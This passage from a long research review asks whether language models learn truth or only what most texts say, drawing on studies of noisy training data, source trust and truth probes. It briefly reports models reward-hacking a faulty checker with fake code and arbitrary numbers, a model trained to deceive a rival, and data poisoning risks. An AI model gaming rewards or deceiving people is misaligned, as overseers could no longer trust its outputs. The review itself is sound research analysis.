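| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

In another variant, the error also followed a fixed rule, this time based on the sum of all the numbers in the problem. No model learned the rule, and the shares were between 53% and 56%, about the same as for random errors. An error is effectively random for a model that can't predict it, even if the error follows a rule.

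Errors can be predictable even when they are inconsistent with each other. In an earlier test on the smallest model, the false rule for addition gave answers that were one too high, and the false rule for subtraction gave answers that were two too low. Despite this inconsistency, the model ranked the correct solution higher in only 49.0% of pairs.

The shares below 50% could mean that the models had shifted towards the false answers, or only that they assigned less probability to the right ones. The random and predictable corpora also contained different problems. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer still had 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer that the corpus would have used. Predictable errors also take less space to store, so the result is compatible with the compression hypothesis but doesn't show that compression is the cause.

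Model design may matter too. With random errors, a 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 had a share of 51.2%, while the 418-million-parameter model in the table, which uses the newer Qwen3 design, had 56.8%. The models with more than a billion parameters made less than half a pass over their training text, and most of their results come from two runs. All of this work is by one author, Krestnikov, who studied one family of mathematical problems and makes no claims about commercial models.

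### When the false rule is more common

If true and false rules are equally easy to learn, a model should prefer the more common one. Krestnikov varied the proportions for the smallest model. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 70%, it did so in 85% of pairs, and at 80%, in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

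A perfect imitator would prefer the more common solution in every pair, so these figures show how reliably a very small model learns the majority view. They aren't evidence that it resists falsehood.

Evidence from ordinary pretraining suggests that frequency matters, although this evidence does not involve competing answers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through ten stages of training and found that the more often a fact appeared, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly. The relationship was roughly linear and formed early.

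Krestnikov tested whether the results extend to ordinary prose by altering the names, places and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the consistent version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo" throughout the corpus. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they were no more resistant to a consistent falsehood in prose than in algebra.

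The opposite result, that models favour the truth over random errors, remains untested on prose. Models preferred the original to a randomly altered paragraph in about 70% of pairs, but this figure means little. A typical paragraph had eight substitutions, which allowed far too many false versions to list, so even a model with no overall preference for the truth would have rated the original as more likely in nearly every pair. Paragraphs with a single substitution have few enough wrong answers to list, about 2,800, but their small probabilities add up. Even a model trained only on unaltered text put just 5.6% of its probability on the right answer, so this test can't detect a preference either.

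### Older experiments with wrong labels

Researchers who train image classifiers on wrongly labelled pictures had found a similar contrast years earlier. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over s wrong labels. The right label has frequency 1 − ε and each wrong one has ε/s. They are equally common when

ε = s / (s + 1).

If there are ten classes and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors go to one wrong label, the limit is 50%. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives these limits and reports that the accuracy of small neural networks fell sharply near them.

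Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found the same limits on standard image collections. When more than 50% of the labels had the same error, networks learned the wrong label. The probabilities the networks gave to each label roughly matched the frequencies of labels among similar training images. Below the limit, the networks were accurate because their output was only the most probable label, not because they had detected the errors. Krestnikov's nine points would be in addition to this effect.

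Errors do the most damage when they are concentrated. In an example from Drory and colleagues, an annotator sorting pictures into cats and dogs labels every poodle as a cat. Few of the labels are wrong overall, but the network has no correctly labeled poodles to learn from. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels on handwritten digits at random, accuracy stayed close to 100%, but when they changed 20% in concentrated groups, it fell to about 80%, which means the network got almost everything in those groups wrong. Oyen and colleagues found that errors placed where they did the most harm lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

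The same reasoning applies to text. A corpus can be 99% accurate overall and still be mostly wrong about one subject, and only its accuracy on that subject matters for questions about it.

A recent parallel comes from reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning in which a model tries out answers and a program rewards the good ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random mistakes by the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. This setting is harsher than pretraining because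 a model in reinforcement learning produces its own examples and can make a rewarded error more and more common, whereas the share of false texts in a corpus is fixed.

### Myths, propaganda and textbook errors

Many popular myths are single claims, and the compression hypothesis predicts little advantage for the truth over those. Storing "Canberra" as the capital of Australia takes about as much space as storing "Sydney", and neither follows from a general rule. The usual wrong answer is also easy to predict. We should therefore expect a model to hold such a belief roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the training text, at least until fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which fits this expectation. However, their result doesn't test the hypothesis, because it doesn't compare consistent myths with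 scattered errors of equal frequency.

Conspiracy theories about the same event often contradict one another. If ten theories name ten culprits, each theory may be less probable than the official account, so a model at low temperature may well give the official account even when most texts reject it. But the experiments with several false rules suggest that this division doesn't lower the total probability the model gives to the false accounts. At temperature 1, it could still name one of the ten culprits most of the time.

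Coordinated propaganda is a worse case. Rolnick and colleagues assumed in their experiments with image classifiers that the wrong labels came from a random process, not an opponent. A campaign that repeats one story in many places breaks that assumption. It removes the small advantage that truth has over scattered errors, so the outcome depends on how many texts tell each story. The campaign only has to outnumber accurate texts on its own subject, as in the poodle example. A campaign that spreads many incompatible stories may confuse readers but is less likely to make a model settle on any one of them.

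Errors in textbooks and scientific papers spread by copying. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in databases of material properties that software compiles from published papers. If later papers repeat a wrong value for a material, it can become the majority value, and no purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the correct one.

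Their alternative is to check values against the laws of physics. Equations that connect different properties of a crystal caught eight of ten realistic errors in measurements of two materials, and such a check often also shows which value is wrong. This works because a false value has consequences that conflict with independent measurements, no matter how many texts copy the error.

A language model might benefit in a similar way if its corpus connects a false claim to facts that contradict it. One of Krestnikov's experiments gives some support for this. When the problems included steps that checked the result of a consistent false rule against another area of mathematics, the smallest model preferred the right solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%, and the largest model in 61%, up from 51%. Because these figures are pairwise, some of the increase could again come from false answers splitting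 their probability. If the effect is real, a model should reject a false explanation in engineering, which leads to wrong predictions that other texts contradict, more easily than a false date that nothing else depends on.

In Krestnikov's experiments, true and false solutions had the same format, so neither the style nor the source of a solution indicated whether to trust it. On the web, however, a vaccine myth rarely looks like a medical review, and a model that can tell them apart has information beyond how often each answer appears.

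## Can a model learn which sources to believe?

Counting texts gives a medical review and an anonymous forum post equal weight. A reader who knew how often each kind of source was right could do better. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the sources err independently. A source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by r/(1 − r). The factor is 19 for a source that is right 95% of the time, but only 1.5 for one that is right 60% of the time. Seven of the weaker sources that agree multiply the odds by 1.5⁷, or about 17, so the reader should believe one strong source over all seven.

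A language model could use sources in two ways. It might recognise from a passage what kind of author is writing and continue as that author would. Pretraining directly rewards this, because knowing the author makes the next word easier to predict. The model might also take in more from reliable texts during training, so that their claims shape its answers even when a question mentions no source. It is less obvious that pretraining would produce this. (To say that a model "trusts" a source means only that text from that source changes the model's answers more.)

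### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues proposed the persona hypothesis to explain how a model could separate truth from falsehood without being trained on truth labels. They treat the training text as the work of many agents, such as the BBC or the conspiracy website InfoWars, each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, but the agents that are usually right resemble one another, for example in how formally they write or which facts they accept, so they form a cluster, or persona. According to the hypothesis, a model infers the persona from the context, represents it in its activations and generates text to match. This can work only if truthful agents share features that show in their text.

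In symbols, the model's answer is a weighted average over personas:

p(answer | context) = Σ_k p(persona k | context) · p(answer | persona k, context).

Suppose careful authors write 30% of the texts on some question and are right 90% of the time, while careless authors write the rest and are right 20% of the time. The average text is then right 41% of the time. Suppose someone then words the question in a way that careful authors use ten times as often as careless ones. The probability that the author is careful rises from 30% to 81%, and a model that imitates the texts perfectly gives the right answer 77% of the time. If careless authors use the wording ten times as often, the figure drops to 23%. So a model that only predicts its corpus can beat the average text at temperature 1, but it will do worse than the average text for people who word their questions the way careless authors do.

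The hypothesis also predicts that truthfulness carries over between topics. If a passage has features typical of the truthful persona, the model should continue it truthfully even on a topic it has never seen the passage's author write about.

### Tests on a language model

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether they could predict, from a model's activations on a question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. They put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a Llama model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained probes on its activations to make this prediction. The best probe reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. Probes on the instruction that precedes every question did no better than chance, and the score rose as the model read more of the question.

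The model has not written an answer at this point, so Joshi and colleagues think the probe picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Topic alone does not explain the result, because the probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories. But the probe could also be detecting questions that are hard for Alpaca, which would not require a persona.

For the second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are mostly unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality, for example, does not help answer a question about weather and climate. They also fine-tuned versions on false answers and on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to check whether practice at answering questions would help by itself.

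| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Other misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Practice did not help. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, and even 20 examples in the prompt improved truthfulness substantially. We would expect this if the examples select a behaviour that the model already has.

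The last column is less encouraging. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve its score by learning to contradict the question. On 83 misconceptions from a different collection, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by 23 points, which is outside the margin. So there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new questions than that truthfulness does.

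### An arithmetic world with two kinds of author

Neither test shows that the persona comes from the corpus. To examine that, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Truthful agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%. In a comparison corpus, each agent was truthful about some operators but not others, so no group of agents was truthful in general.

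Four more agents appeared in the training text with only three of the four operators, and the researchers asked the model what these agents would write for the fourth. When the corpus contained a truthful persona, the model gave true answers for the agent that had been truthful on the other three operators and false answers for the agent that had been untruthful on all three. Without a truthful persona, it gave false answers even for the most truthful agent. Among the agents seen with all four operators, the closest match agreed with this agent on two operators but was wrong about the fourth, and the model copied that error. The model had seen true answers for every operator, but nothing in the corpus linked the true answers for one operator to those for the others.

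In an earlier version of the paper, Joshi and colleagues also trained one probe to read the true answer from the model's activations and another to read the false one. Whichever agent was writing, the probes found the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, far more often than the control probes did. So the model apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent. If large models do the same, fine-tuning would only have to change which answer they output.

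This world is much tidier than the web. Every equation begins with its agent's name, whereas a web page may give few clues to its author. Truthful agents also agree about nearly everything, and the true answers are no harder to compute than the false ones. On the web, true statements may tend to appear near other true statements (the truth co-occurrence hypothesis). That would help a model learn which sources to believe, but experts in different fields may not write alike.

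### Learning a source's track record

Other experiments name the sources and vary how reliable they are. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a named source, each of which agreed with one of the outlets. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. For the other 20 chatbots, the training text included only the two conflicting accounts, and the model then had to say what each chatbot does.

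| Reliability of TechNews | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with TechNews | 60% | 92% | 100% | 98% |

The model could not answer these questions by counting accounts, because each outlet had given one. It had to use the outlets' records on other chatbots. When TechNews was 75% reliable, the model gave TechNews's account 92% of the time, which is close to the best policy of always following the more reliable outlet. However, the task only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act as the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, the early results were inconclusive.

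In this experiment, the model may have learned more from TechNews, or it may have stored both accounts equally well and picked the one from TechNews when asked. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) separated the two possibilities by training in two stages.

The researchers used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. In the first stage, a definition might tell the model that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, while separate documents contained questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, and only definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra with the reliable tag, the answers described a queen. With the unreliable tag, "abc" might be defined as Socrates but live in the United Kingdom according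 to the answers. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings, with the same two tags but no questions.

When the researchers then asked about the new strings, the 2.8-billion-parameter model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. It is "meta-learning" because the model learned how to learn, and "implicit" because nobody designed the training to teach it that. The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters, and it also appeared in an image classifier.

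### How ordinary training could produce trust

Their main explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. It has four steps:

1. In the first stage, learning a reliable definition also helps the model to answer questions about that string. Learning an unreliable one makes its answers worse.
2. Training on small batches of examples tends to lead to parameters at which different batches push in similar directions. The model can make reliable definitions push the same way as their questions at little cost, but doing this for unreliable definitions would raise its loss.
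3. The tag therefore comes to control how far learning a definition affects answers to questions.
4. When a new definition arrives with the reliable tag, learning it changes the model's answers as well, even though the training text contains no questions about it.

Measurements support part of this account. Before the second stage began, the gradients of new definitions and their questions were more similar when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The effect also weakened as the batches grew, and it almost disappeared when a batch held nearly the whole dataset. But the models did worse at everything with large batches, so the weakening does not establish the cause.

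The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the model stores the two kinds of definition separately and learns to look up only the reliable kind. But probes of the model's activations could not identify which tag had introduced a string, which is evidence against the model checking the tag when it answers. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Neither explanation easily accounts for this. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source, although it did better with the reliable tag when all the training took place in one stage.

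In these experiments, as in the one with the chatbots, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training text. The model never compares its claims with the world. A conspiracy website would therefore also count as reliable if many other pages repeated its claims, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could poison a model, by accident or on purpose.

### Style as a stand-in for accuracy

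Most web text has no reliability tag, but it does have a style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on ordinary text already learn more from some styles than from others. They invented 1,000 people and wrote ten short biographies of each, five in one style and five in another with different facts, such as a different birth date and university. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on these biographies, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from the first style. A model with no preference would score 50%.

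| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The test sentences were short and plain, which might have favoured newspapers. But when the researchers rewrote them in the style of a novel, the preference for newspaper facts over those from novels rose slightly, to 64.8%. Within one family of models, the larger ones had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. Two Chinese models also preferred newspapers to social media.

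Li and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the tag experiments: during pretraining, newspaper text agreed with other text more often than novels did, so the model learned to rely on it more. To test this, they continued training with extra biographies, written in a neutral style, that supported either the newspapers or the novels. When the extra texts supported both equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported the novels nine times out of ten, the model preferred facts from novels, even about people the extra texts did not mention.

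So formality has no fixed advantage. A model uses it as a proxy for accuracy, which it has no direct way to measure. The researchers changed the preference by fine-tuning and did not vary the pretraining text, so the original cause remains a hypothesis. The preference is also modest. Even in the most lopsided comparison, the novel's version was more probable in over a third of cases.

### Documents in the prompt

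After training, a model often has to judge sources it has never seen, because a search engine or a user puts documents in its prompt. Unlike training, reading a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues moved their definitions into the prompt, the model used them, but implicit meta-learning did not occur. A model that learned more from encyclopaedias than from fan fiction might therefore still repeat fan fiction that someone shows it.

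Models rank the sources in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version, even though both copies came from the same user. When two different users backed the claim but were named above a single table, the models still favoured the government's version. So the models responded mostly to the repeated text, and a second user added little. Instructing them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and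 colleagues removed up to 79% of the effect in one small model by fine-tuning it to give the same answer with and without the repetition.

Even without repetition, models often fail to act on their own judgement of a source. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, a test of media literacy, wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and the anonymous forum 4chan. They labelled each document with its source and told the models to disregard untrustworthy ones. The test has three tasks:

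- Ignoring a dubious source: the only document that answers the question is unreliable, so the model should decline to answer. GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, repeated the unreliable claim at least 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with error rates from 37% for 4chan to 71% for fan fiction.
- Resolving a contradiction: a reliable and an unreliable document disagree. Here o3 was wrong in only 1% to 8% of cases for nearly every pair of sources, and GPT-4o in 10% to 34%.
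- Filtering a summary: the model summarises a topic from one reliable and one unreliable document. With 4chan, fan fiction or unattributed text as the unreliable source, material from it got into 41% to 56% of the summaries by o3 and 5% to 25% of those by Gemini.

The large gap between the first two tasks suggests that the models could tell the sources apart, and when asked directly, all of them named the better source. But they acted on the difference mainly when a better document was available. Once, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better overall. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the error rates are probably out of date.

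A more recent study, from October 2026, measured how much weight models give to advice when the prompt states exactly how reliable it is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt described a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If an option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r, and if it is wrong, with probability (1 − r)/3. Advice to choose an option should therefore multiply its odds by

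3r / (1 − r).

The factor is 1 at r = 25%, so the advice is worthless, and 0 at r = 0, so the model should rule the option out. Instead, the models chose an option more often when told that a predictor with 0% accuracy had chosen it. The rate rose from 49% to 73% for a small Gemma model and from 49% to 79% for a small Qwen model. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by 361, but on average it multiplied them by about 1.5 for Gemma and 4.3 for Qwen.

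These models can use negative information, since they became less likely to choose an option when a professor said it was wrong. They also gave a professor's suggestion more weight than a dog's. But the dog's suggestion still raised the odds of choosing an option at least about sevenfold, and even a suggestion from a "malicious actor" trying to mislead the model raised them by around half. Guo and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning that rewards following hints may be responsible. They tested only models with about two to four billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

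### When a well-written falsehood wins

Counting how many texts support each answer fails when most of them share an error. Cues about a text's source can help a model avoid such errors, because a source that is accurate on one set of questions can also be accurate on another. Medical reviews, for example, agree with most other texts on thousands of undisputed facts. A model could learn from this agreement to rely on text of that kind, and then follow it on a question where more texts repeat a popular myth.

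The training experiments don't show whether a model's learned trust in a source is strong enough to outweigh a larger number of texts that contradict it. In their main comparisons, Berglund and colleagues and Li and colleagues used equal numbers of texts for each side. In the one direct test of a good source against a repeated claim, the model favored the repeated claim, but both appeared in the prompt rather than in the training data.

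Cues fail when a false text shares the features of reliable ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real articles from the news agency Reuters with articles on the same events from unreliable websites, and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Both kinds of article use a news style. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the invented documents, where the styles differed more. Gemini's rose from 9% to 24%, but nearly all of its errors were "I don't know" answers. It could identify Reuters as the more trustworthy source and still not use its version.

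A usually reliable source can also mislead a model. In one version of the tag experiment, each tag was right only 95% of the time. The model then absorbed the occasional *false* definition with the good tag more than the occasional true one with the bad tag. The uncorrected errors in EU law carry the same risk, since few texts look more authoritative than an official directive. Labelling the training text with its sources would expose some imitations, but it would not help with the real source's own errors.

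The more a model relies on source cues, the more a convincing imitation of a reliable source can mislead it. In the calculation at the start of this section, a false text that passes for the strong source outweighs seven texts from honest but weak sources, though it would be outvoted seven to one if the model simply counted texts.

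## Do models represent truth, or only what most texts say?

A model that relies more on some sources than on others may still have no general way to separate true statements from false ones. To find one, researchers have looked for a truth direction, which is a direction in a model's activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They have found such directions for ordinary facts in many models. But most texts also get ordinary facts right, so these directions might represent truth or only common belief.

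### Building and testing a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers run hundreds of true and false statements through the model and save the vector that one layer computes at the last token of each. They then fit a linear classifier, which gives each number in the vector a weight:

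p(true) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the saved vector, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability. The weights define the truth direction. A quicker method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones:

w = μ_T − μ_F.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe. Fitted linear classifiers were the most accurate, and the difference of averages did reasonably well. A small neural network did worse than the fitted linear classifiers, although it can learn more complicated boundaries. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

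An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers steer the model. While it works on an answer, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations,

h → h + α(μ_T − μ_F),

and check whether true answers become more likely. If they do, something along that direction influences the answers, though it need not be truth.

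*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without any labels. The method answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", and a probe gives the two answers probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The minimum is small when one of them is near zero, so including it keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

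In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a model's answers became more truthful when they steered it along truth-related directions as it wrote, a method they called inference-time intervention. That same year, Marks and Tegmark described a "geometry of truth", in which simple true and false statements separate roughly along a direction that often carries over from one dataset to another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that Marks and Tegmark also steered models along difference-of-averages directions, with strong effects.

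The direction that separated true statements from false ones could shift when a statement contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in 2024 by finding two directions. One separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated, and the other reverses with negation. A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" picks up a mixture of both, so it may misjudge "Paris is not the capital of Italy". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 94% accurate on new statements, using one layer of Llama 3 8B.

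### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model would compute such a direction when pretraining never marks a statement as true. The explanation rests on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear together and so do false ones. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, it is more likely than most texts to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better. This hypothesis resembles the persona hypothesis but is simpler, and it does not require truthful and untruthful authors to write in different styles.

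For evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 articles about news events, where annotators had marked about 71,000 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random across the articles, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

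This evidence is weaker than it looks, because labels of this kind record whether a text presents an event as having happened. In the sentence "The two sides did not sign a treaty", the signing is labelled certainly false, but the sentence may well be true. The figures show that articles that deny one event tend to deny others, but not that articles that make one false claim tend to make more.

To test whether clustering alone could produce a truth direction, the researchers built a toy world with no stylistic cues. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. One text might pair the capital of France with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the program draws both at random.

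Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and there are a great many attributes to choose from. When it predicts the last token, it could ignore the first pair and always put probability ρ on the correct attribute. Or it could check whether the first attribute was right. If it was, the model can put all its probability on the correct attribute, which saves −log₂ ρ bits. If it was wrong, the model can spread its probability evenly, which saves −log₂(1 − ρ) bits. The average saving is

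H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5 the average saving is 1 bit, its maximum. At ρ = 0.99 the check saves 6.6 bits on each false text but only 0.01 on each true one, an average of about 0.08 bits. So the reward for detecting falsehood is small, but not zero, when falsehood is rare.

In the main experiment, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model learned in two phases. It memorised the attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even in false texts. A probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, when the separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute whenever the first pair was false. Making falsehoods rarer delayed the second phase, but it still occurred at ρ = 0.999.

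The researchers worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model:

1. To predict the last token, the model adds up contributions from the first subject and the first attribute.
2. The subject "France" contributes plus Paris and minus France. The attribute "Paris" contributes minus Paris and plus France.
3. In a true text these contributions cancel. If the text gives Rome instead, Rome contributes minus Rome and plus Italy, so nothing cancels.
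4. The model then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. The vector is shorter in a true text, so rescaling enlarges what remains of it, including the prediction for the second subject.

If every contribution has a strength of one, the combined contribution has length 0 in a true text and length 2 in a false one. The model is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one. Rescaling also makes it possible to detect the difference with a linear probe. In the fully trained model, probes did no better than chance just before rescaling and worked just after it.

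Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small models of two to nine layers on real sentences, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false, and saw the same two phases. The process therefore works on ordinary sentences, but the researchers supplied the pairing themselves, so the results do not show that the web contains enough such pairing for the process to occur.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text, on sentences about the languages that people speak. The correct language was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers, and steering the model towards "true" made the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis. However, any model that continues the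 pattern of its prompt would also do worse after false sentences, and the researchers describe their mechanism as one of probably several.

### What counts as true in the toy world

In the toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in the training text. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". Their mechanism compares a statement with the answer the model has memorised, which is the most frequent one.

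Suppose most texts in such a world named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model would memorise Sydney, the contributions would cancel for that answer, and a probe would classify "Canberra" as false. A direction that arises this way detects departures from the majority view, so it would not make a model more truthful than the most common answer in its corpus.

Clustering could in principle do better. If the few texts that give Canberra as the answer also got most other facts right, a model could predict Canberra in texts it had identified as careful. It might then represent Canberra as the answer that goes with other true statements. The toy world cannot test this, because its false attributes are random and no wrong answer becomes the most common.

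### Two labels that agree on ordinary facts

Researchers usually train truth probes on facts like capital cities, where the common belief is also true. The table shows how a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks common belief would each score four statements.

| Statement | Probe that tracks truth | Probe that tracks common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | High | High |
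| Rome is the capital of France | Low | Low |
| Ostriches bury their heads in the sand | Low | High |
| Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand | High | Low |

Only claims that most people get wrong can distinguish the probes, so adding more statements like the two about France would not help. Even common misconceptions are imperfect tests, because many web pages debunk famous myths, so most texts about a myth may not repeat it.

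Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly matching labels can mislead. In this experiment, a model learned to report a secret bit (0 or 1) correctly to an ally and to report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations might be tracking either. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. When Jayabahu used the probe to read the true bit in conversations with rivals, it scored 0.006, which means it ranked nearly every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The true bit was still there, but the first set of labels had not been able to single it out. (The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement.)

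Marks and Tegmark controlled for the possibility that a probe detects probable text rather than true text. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes the dataset they used, which has no factual content and only distinguishes likely next tokens from unlikely ones. This control helps to rule out a probe that measures how predictable the wording is. It does not rule out one that measures common belief, because a belief can be popular even if each sentence that expresses it is rare.

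Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two probing methods, contrast-consistent search and one that uses labels, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to negated statements. They also argued that even if a model had beliefs, these methods would probably not find them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features meet the conditions of contrast-consistent search. For example, a probe that detects only whether a question mentions a river could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question that does, and the reverse for all others. These probabilities are consistent and confident, so the probe's loss is zero, but they carry no information about which answers are true. Common belief also meets the conditions,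 since people who accept a claim mostly reject its denial. In the paper's experiments, methods without labels found whichever feature was most prominent. The researchers expect future methods of this kind to have the same difficulty, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

Labels rule out the river probe, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a label records only whether a statement is true, not whether the model has learned anything about it. A model that never encountered the city of Bissau in training has no basis for classifying a statement about it as true or false, but a probe with only those two categories will classify it anyway.

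### Tests where truth and belief come apart

Few studies have tested probes on claims that many people get wrong, and the results do not all point the same way.

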